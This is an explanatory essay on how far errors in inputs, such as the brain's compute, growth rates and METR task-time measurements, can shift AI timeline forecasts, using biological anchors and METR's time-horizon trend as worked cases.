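# Which AI risk arguments survive errors of several orders of magnitude

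## How an error in an input reaches the conclusion of a forecast

Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence usually depend on numerical estimates. Someone who expects AI to match human researchers within a decade has estimated how much computation that would take and how fast the supply of computation is growing. Someone who wants governments to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe has estimated the probability of the catastrophe and the value of what it would destroy. Many of these inputs are little better than guesses. Forecasters have often used the amount of computation a human brain performs as a guide to what AI would need, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of the field that estimates of this amount differ by orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two are a factor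 of a hundred and six are a factor of a million.

A number that may be wrong by a factor of a million can still be useful, depending on how the argument uses it. In some forecasts such an error shifts a date by six or ten years, and in some calculations it multiplies the answer by a million. In some models, an error of only twenty per cent can change which of two quite different futures the model predicts. The same few pieces of arithmetic recur in all nine of the published forecasts, models and calculations that follow.

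Forecasters distinguish timelines from takeoff. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Takeoff is the period from the first large-scale automation of work or research by AI to AI far beyond human ability. For both, forecasters usually measure progress in computation, or compute, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply the computation used to train a system by this gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, explains this definition at length.

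### What it means for a conclusion to survive

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its outputs change. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, instructs officials to do this and to calculate switching values. A switching value is the input value at which a proposal stops being worth the money. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2,000,000 and a net benefit of about £582,000. The switching value of the initial cost is £2,582,000, so an overrun of 29% would reduce the net benefit to zero. Equipment is a smaller item, so its cost could rise to about two and a half times the estimate before the project stopped being worth the money.

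AI forecasts need the same test over a far wider range. A conclusion survives an error of n orders of magnitude in an input if multiplying or dividing that input by 10ⁿ, with the other inputs fixed, doesn't change whether the conclusion is true. By that standard, the conclusion that the Treasury's project is worth its cost does not survive an error of one order of magnitude in either item.

Whether a conclusion survives an error depends partly on its exact wording. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 expects AI to reach some requirement in six years, and a million-fold error in the requirement would add another six. The expected date would move from 2032 to 2038, so the conclusion "before 2050" would survive the error but "before 2035" would not. Some inputs also have a maximum value, which limits how far too low an estimate can be. A probability of 10% can be too low by a factor of ten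 at most, but it can be too high by any factor.

### A wrong level under steady growth

Suppose effective compute stands at C today and grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it has reached C·e^(gt). If some ability requires an amount R, the wait is

t = ln(R/C) / g

Now let the true requirement be k times larger. The wait becomes ln(kR/C)/g. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this is the old wait plus

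ln(k) / g

The second expression is the date-shift formula. R and C are both level parameters, which are inputs that set a target or a starting point. Overestimating today's compute, C, by a factor k causes the same delay as underestimating R by k. The shift does not depend on how far away the target was to begin with. The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple, so it is 1.39 for fourfold growth and 2.30 for tenfold. Since ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, a million-fold error shifts the date by about 10 years at fourfold growth and 6 at tenfold.

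In the panel discussion *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to the inventor Ray Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by seventeen and a billion by twenty-six. Those figures imply that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. The compute used to train leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that pace, a millionfold error would delay the forecast by less than nine years.

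| Growth per year | Delay from a 10-fold error | Delay from a 1,000-fold error | Delay from a million-fold error | Whole wait for a gap of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 17 years | 34 years | 68 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

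*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls compute-based forecasts extremely sensitive because modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can move their predictions by decades. This cannot happen if growth is steady and fast. At fivefold growth a year, an estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 10¹⁴ to move the prediction by twenty years. When small changes do move a forecast by decades, the most likely reason is that the forecast assumes growth is slow or will slow down.

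### Wrong growth rates and slowing growth

The logarithm does not shrink an error in g, because g stands outside it. Closing a gap of 10¹² takes 12 years at tenfold yearly growth and about 20 at fourfold. A forecaster who assumes tenfold growth when fourfold is right overstates the yearly multiple by a factor of only 2.5, but the forecast is eight years too early. At tenfold growth, the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred million to shift the forecast as much. Over a gap of 10³, the same mistake about growth shifts the forecast by only two years. If g itself is ten times too high, the true wait is ten times as long as forecast, 120 years instead of 12.

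This matters more because researchers have not measured the growth rate of software efficiency well. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the best guess implies that effective compute covers a gap of 10¹² in 7 years. The ends of the 80% interval give 12 years and 5 years, and the published extremes give 16 years and just under 4.

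Growth rates also change with time. If compute grows tenfold a year for four years and 1.5-fold a year after that, it reaches 10⁴ times today's level in 4 years but takes more than eleven further years to reach 10⁶, about 15 in total. Underestimating the requirement a hundredfold, as 10⁴ instead of 10⁶, therefore makes the forecast more than eleven years too early, compared with two years under steady tenfold growth. A millionfold underestimate would make it about 34 years too early. If growth slows quickly enough, compute may never reach the requirement. For example, if compute gains one order of magnitude this year, half of one next year, a quarter the year after and so on, the total gain never exceeds two orders of magnitude, so compute never reaches 10³ times today's level.

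Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine how slower compute growth changes a forecast of the time horizon, the length in human working time of tasks that an AI completes with a stated success rate. They argue that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and they use OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the date by which AI would complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years, because AI covers less of the distance to this harder requirement before growth slows. Their model rules out explosive feedback from AI doing the research itself, and such feedback would shorten the delays.

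There are reasons to expect growth in computing power to slow somewhat. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the share is large, their growth depends more directly on total production. Thomas Kwa's forecast for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, also includes a slowdown. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with the rate falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. Without software improvements, a tenfold error would shift the forecast by about two and a half years at the first rate and about ten years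 at the last.

### Products and critical values

Expected harm is the probability of an event times the loss if it happens, so a probability that is a thousand times too high makes the expected harm a thousand times too high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this to the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, which it counts as a loss of at least 6.5 billion lives. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is 6.5 deaths, and at one in a million it is 6,500. Only the second figure exceeds the limit of 1,000 expected deaths that the paper uses for illustration.

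An argument survives an error that is smaller than its margin. If the expected harm is 500 times the cost of preventing it, the case for prevention survives an error of two orders of magnitude but not of three. Errors in several factors multiply, so three factors that are each ten times too high make the expected harm 1,000 times too high, which exceeds the margin.

A critical value is a value of an input at which a model's behaviour changes in kind. Near a critical value, even a small error in the input can change the conclusion. Suppose AI improves itself, the first doubling of its ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The critical value of b is 1. If b is 0.9, thirty doublings take less than ten years, and in the model, though perhaps not in reality, the total stays below ten years however many more doublings follow. If b is 1.1, which is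 about 1.2 times as large, thirty doublings take about 164 years.

In the debate over whether AI research could accelerate itself, a key input is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained per doubling of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI puts the threshold for r at 1 and finds published estimates on both sides of it, so knowing only the order of magnitude of r doesn't settle the debate. If an input were a hundred times above its threshold, a tenfold error could not bring it below.

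### What sensitivity analyses test

The simplest kind of analysis changes one input at a time and holds the rest at their best estimates. The result is easy to interpret because any change in the answer must come from the input that moved. The definition of survival above is a test of this kind, so it too misses cases where several inputs are wrong together. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows how little such a test covers, using a geometrical argument from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube with the best estimates at its centre, moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only a quarter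 of one per cent of the space.

In a linear model, errors can be examined one at a time because their effects add up. The date-shift formula works this way for errors in R and C, since the delays they cause add up. It does not for errors in R and g, because underestimating the requirement R adds more years of delay when growth g is also slower than expected.

Monte Carlo sampling can test combinations of extreme inputs. The modeller gives each input a range and a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a random value for each and runs the model. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is, and further analysis can apportion that spread among the inputs. In the METR note, Kwa varied one input at a time while sampling the others. The two that mattered most were how slowly gains in ability turn into automated work and how steeply research runs into diminishing returns.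 Kwa concluded that it would take high values of both to push the automation of AI research past 2036.

Sampling still tests only the errors that the modeller allows for. None of the input ranges Kwa lists spans a factor of ten. That is reasonable, since several of the inputs are exponents, but it means no run tests an input error that large. Kwa also drew the inputs independently, so few runs have many inputs badly wrong in the same direction.

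A more serious problem is that every run uses the same equations. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of a model, such as the shape of a curve, and no draw of the inputs changes it. When AI Futures Project replaced an earlier model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), its median date for the full automation of coding moved 3 to 5 years later. Its forecasters say the new modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. One fault in the old model was an assumption that software progress does not get harder as it goes on. The forecasters had not realised they were making this assumption, so they could hardly have tested alternatives to it. One of them thinks that, for forecasts of takeoff, disagreements about the form of a model matter more at this stage than evidence about parameter values. Changing a model does not always move its dates much. AI Futures Project revised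 its modelling again in 2026, and its timelines became only slightly shorter.

Building a second model of a different form tests structure more directly. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out several of the larger model's mechanisms. In its median run, AI still automates more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. This is somewhat reassuring, but Kwa based the small model on the large one, so comparing them would not reveal a mistaken idea that both share.

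Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The accepted age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times the top of his range. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which nobody knew about at the time. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

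Ord and colleagues also offer a way to allow for failures of this sort. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument about it. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety study puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that the study is flawed is one in a thousand, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is flawed. If the study had put the risk at 10%, the same doubt would hardly change the answer. Arguments for near-certain disaster are as vulnerable to structural flaws as arguments for near-certain safety.

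## The biological anchors forecast and the compute needed for human-level AI

Forecasters have tried since at least the 1980s to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs. The history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) begins with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain in 2010. Computers reached the speed he expected roughly on time, but human-level AI did not appear. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ FLOP per second. If he had chosen a figure a hundred times higher, and computing power had doubled every eighteen months, his date would have moved only to about 2020. His bigger mistake was to ask when a computer could run a program as large as the brain and leave out the far larger amount of computation needed to train one.

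*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), released by the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI is roughly AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold, from about 3% a year to 30%. The model has four main inputs: the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of compute, and the most that anyone would spend on a single training run.

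### From the brain to a training requirement

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train transformative AI, but the computation that produced human intelligence must have been enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the brain's role in this argument as a proof of concept. But there are several ways to count the computation that "trained" the brain, and Cotra used six, which she called anchors.

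Most of them start from an estimate of how much computation an adult brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had reviewed the evidence and concluded that the brain probably performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A simple estimate in this range comes from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and each signal might count as about one FLOP. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate and assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶.

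Three of the anchors suppose that transformative AI will be a neural network of the current kind, running at this speed. By comparison with existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute needed for training is then

F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the network uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the network goes through before it gets useful feedback on its performance. If H is one year, each example takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to the report's median of 10³⁸ for long horizons.

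Cotra was least sure of H, the horizon length. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. But she thought transformative AI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to select for that ability. She therefore split the range into short horizons (1 second to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years). The compute requirement is proportional to H, so it varies by nine orders of magnitude across this range.

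The other three anchors work differently:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to grow up, which gives 10²⁴. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.
- The genome anchor keeps the long horizons but replaces the network's parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA.
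- The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so the estimate assumes 10²¹ creatures resembling nematode worms, which together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

Cotra also gave no probability to transformative AI needing less compute than AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of any requirement up to 10²⁷ FLOP. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. The adjustment raised the median of the lifetime anchor from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP and hardly affected the higher anchors.

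### From the requirement to a date

In the model, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until they have reduced it by two to five orders of magnitude. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and this amount doubles every two and a half years up to a limit of 10²⁴. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy. It then grows with that economy, which expands 3% a year.

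*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* attributes about 3.5 orders of magnitude of the model's growth since 2020 to better algorithms, 3.5 to cheaper compute and 6 to bigger budgets. Half of the budget growth comes from the assumed jump in spending from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. The total of 13 orders of magnitude is about what the model's inputs imply for 2050.

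The table gives the median requirement and weight for each anchor. The last column, a simple calculation from the model's inputs, shows the first year in which someone could afford the median requirement if that anchor alone were right. The calculation assumes that the American economy was $21 trillion in 2020 and that each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | First affordable year |
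|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2078 |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | Not this century |

The full model spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, and its dates are somewhat later. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised its results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In 2020 Cotra gave 2050 as her own median, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

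### "Transformative AI is likely this century"

The highest anchor requires 13 orders of magnitude more compute than the lowest and moves the date back by 50 years, but all six dates still fall before 2100. The later orders of magnitude add more years because spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s. Going from the short horizon to the medium one multiplies the requirement by 3,000 and adds eight years, while going from medium to long multiplies it by about 3,000 again and adds nineteen.

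Using the medium-horizon anchor alone, training would still be affordable by 2100 even if the true compute requirement were more than 10,000 times the estimate. By the definition used here, the conclusion survives an error of four orders of magnitude in that anchor, but not five.

The possible range is wider than the medians suggest. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. If the true requirement were 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 22 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's 10²³, the conclusion would be false. Even if better algorithms removed five orders of magnitude, training would take 10⁴⁰ FLOP, while the largest run anyone could afford in 2100 would be a little over 10³⁶.

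So "likely this century" depends on how much probability is assigned to the highest compute requirements. Cotra put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, being enough. She could see how someone might say a third instead, and the conclusion would then probably be false unless the evolution anchor added enough probability.

Her case for treating evolution as a generous estimate is fairly strong. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution performed in one second, and AlphaStar can do far more than the earliest jellyfish. Natural selection was also wasteful, since populations were much larger than an efficient search would use and survival depended a great deal on luck. However, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the estimate covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment. Rerunning evolution would require simulating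 both, and the environment could take much more computation than the brains. This makes the anchor doubtful as a strict upper bound. That matters less if a training method that needs less computation works, and most of the forecast's weight is on such methods.

Slower growth is a bigger threat to the conclusion. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, forecast several quantities close to the model's inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into the model and left the compute requirement unchanged. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5 years over the whole period, and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5.

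| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The conclusion holds under the median answers but not under the slowest. There is good reason to discount the slow answers, however, because the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Hadshar found that this forecast was already wrong in 2023.

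When the organisers asked them directly, the same people gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. With their own inputs, the model gives about 35%. They evidently rejected something in its structure, most likely the assumption that transformative AI will follow once someone can pay for the compute. Karnofsky lists this assumption among the reasons the forecast could be too early, because developers also need a way to give an AI vast numbers of attempts at a task such as scientific research. He thought several decades of strong incentives would probably solve such problems. A better estimate of the brain's computation will not persuade anyone who disagrees with him about that.

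### "The median is about 2050"

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks it was right about most of the hard questions. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and effective compute was a sensible way to measure the improvement. But by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the biological anchors median in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late.

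The best evidence about the cause comes from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's later extension of the model with newer data and companies' plans. Alexander argues that most of the results also apply to the original model.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Crox's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
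| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The other two assumptions imply the 2.8.) The forecasts of spending and prices were close, though they didn't account for companies also making their training runs longer. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

Alexander puts the compute gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth at the assumed rate of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, around 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 12, around 2032. At the assumed rate, the estimated compute requirement would have to be wrong by more than five orders of magnitude to move the date by the same ten years. At the faster rate, the requirement would have to be 10⁵⁴ FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude above the evolution anchor, to delay the date to 2050. Crox reran Davidson's model with the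 new figures and got 2030.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold every year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and kept growing at that rate, it would reach the lifetime anchor around 2025 and the evolution anchor around 2037. The 50-year spread in the earlier table shrinks to about 13 years. The later dates are unreliable because spending cannot grow at this pace indefinitely, but the first can already be checked. Effective compute has probably passed 10²⁸ FLOP and economic growth has not increased tenfold, so the median for the lifetime anchor was too low.

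The estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classification. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took six classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012. The best system of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. On average, the compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

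Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers had worked directly on this narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet work directly on the efficiency of training transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, 1.7-fold would have been well short of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the study accounts for about two thirds of the error and the adjustment for one third. Alexander thinks the study's figure was low because the task was easy. Researchers had already found most of the improvements available at AlexNet's level, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

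Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on, and her spreadsheet let them change its assumptions. The model used a distribution covering more than twenty orders of magnitude for the training requirement, but a single fixed path for the price of compute and for each anchor's algorithmic progress. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that fixing such important inputs made the model overconfident. He also thought algorithms would improve faster than it assumed.

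A rough calculation supports him. If effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude and training compute grows 2.8-fold a year, raising annual algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold brings the date forward by about eight years. Sampling the rate of algorithmic progress from that range would have shown how much it mattered and made early dates more probable. The published model gave a probability of only about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030.

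The median date was also more sensitive to the compute requirement than the conclusion about the century was. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one hardly changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This is true for the weights Cotra chose, but someone who put all the weight on short horizons would have got a date in the 2030s from the same prices, budgets and algorithms.

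Alexander uses METR's time-horizon measurements as evidence about the right value of H, and concludes that seconds are too short and years are probably unnecessary. The comparison is loose because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while H is how much experience a network needs per piece of feedback, and a network trained on short examples may still manage long tasks.

### Objections to the method itself

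The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was a complicated wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any computation, including a simulation of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no asteroid hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it turns its assumptions into a date.

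He understates the objection in his reply. If the price of compute had stopped falling in 2025 and the other inputs stayed as they were, the largest affordable training run by 2100 would be about 10³⁰ FLOP. This would be enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, but not for the medians of the other four, which have most of the weight. With the slow, limited algorithmic progress assumed in the original model, the conclusion "likely this century" does depend on cheaper hardware.

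The forecast depends much less on hardware if algorithms improve threefold a year and the limit on their improvement is removed. The medium-horizon requirement then becomes affordable around 2034, even at 2025 prices. Nostalgebraist also complained, in an aside, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks this was the more important criticism, and that nostalgebraist was right in general to suspect that a complicated model might depend on one or two poorly researched numbers.

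Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason to estimate how much computation an artificial system needs from the computation in brains or evolution, because engineers and natural selection work so differently. He also expected new kinds of AI that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent. For comparison, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but building them was routine by 1920. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce human-level AI, researchers would probably find better ones first.

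Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism targets assumptions the report does not make about how people will build transformative AI and how directly the compute estimates translate into a date. The report can be useful even if nobody ever trains a brain-sized network in the way it describes. If a crude and expensive method would work by some date, cleverer methods can only bring that date forward.

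The main defence of biological anchors is that they are for "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines, a phrase from the title of a follow-up post on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. He claimed that AI models would soon be comparable in size to the human brain, and that during this century the world would probably go from having too little compute to run such a model to having more than is necessary even on quite cautious estimates. Both claims depend on few of the report's detailed assumptions. He also pointed out that the evolution anchor, which he considered very conservative, still gave about a 50% chance by 2100.

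The forecast has held up well as an upper bound, because its error in algorithmic progress made the estimated date too late, which doesn't invalidate an upper bound. The argument still requires the crude method to work at some affordable scale. Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons applies to this assumption, and good estimates of growth don't answer it.

Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. By 2026, no new paradigm had broken the trends. The largest change was that developers began to let models do much more computation while answering, and this seemed to Alexander too small to count. But Yudkowsky had said that timelines would be shorter than the report's, either because existing methods would succeed sooner or because someone would replace them. The first seems to be happening, so he got the direction right, although the replacement he emphasised has not been needed.

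Other critics had concluded from the model's obvious uncertainty that they need not worry about AI arriving soon. Alexander objects that a forecast can be wrong in either direction, and that this one predicted too late a date, a possibility they had ignored. One case does not show that AI forecasts usually predict dates that are too late, and Moravec's date was too early. But someone who distrusted the biological anchors in 2020 should have put more probability on both the 2030s and the next century.

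## METR's time-horizon trend and a tenfold measurement error

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's forecasting method. Researchers measure the length of tasks that existing AI systems can complete, then extend the trend to longer tasks. Unlike the biological anchors forecast, this method doesn't start from a guess about how much computation human-level AI would need. METR's summary of the paper contains the claim to test here, that a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would change the arrival dates by only about two years.

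### From task times to a trend

METR's early 2026 task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

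Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in an analysis for METR (2026), and it is equivalent to

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They equal 1 when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore shortens its horizon about tenfold.

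A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The AI's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, so it is not 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, always fails about a third, and sometimes completes the rest.

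To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for systems released between 2019 and early 2025. It has shortened since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By November 2026, METR's figure was 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

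### What a tenfold error does to the dates

Suppose every horizon that METR has reported is k times too long. Correcting the error moves the line down without changing its slope, so the date-shift formula applies. With growth expressed as a doubling time d, the delay is

d × log₂(k)

A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months if the doubling time is 7 months and 12 months if it is 3.6 months. A million-fold error is about 20 doublings, which take 11.6 years at the slower rate and 6 years at the faster one.

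METR's arithmetic was right in 2025, and faster growth has since halved the delay that a tenfold measurement error would cause. The delay depends on how fast horizons double, and in 2025 METR was fairly confident only that they were doubling between one and four times a year. A tenfold error would mean a delay of 40 months at one doubling a year and 10 months at four.

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, AI would succeed at 50% of month-long software tasks by about April 2027 at the faster doubling rate and May 2028 at the slower one. If all the measured horizons are ten times too long, those dates become April 2028 and April 2030. The conclusion that AI will reach this level before 2030 therefore survives a tenfold error at the faster rate but narrowly fails at the slower one. The conclusion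 that it will do so before 2035 survives an error of seven orders of magnitude at the faster rate and three at the slower one.

### How wrong the measurements may be

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote for METR in January 2026 that people overstate the precision of the measurements. The confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for the newest systems because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, that interval covers about two years of progress. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this task suite is unreliable.

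Those intervals mainly reflect the choice of tasks, but Barry also examined choices made in the analysis. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and leaving these out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, because the model did unusually well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

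Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise can inflate the horizons of the best systems, because they depend heavily on the tasks with the longest recorded times, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. With this correction and the public tasks removed, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original figure.

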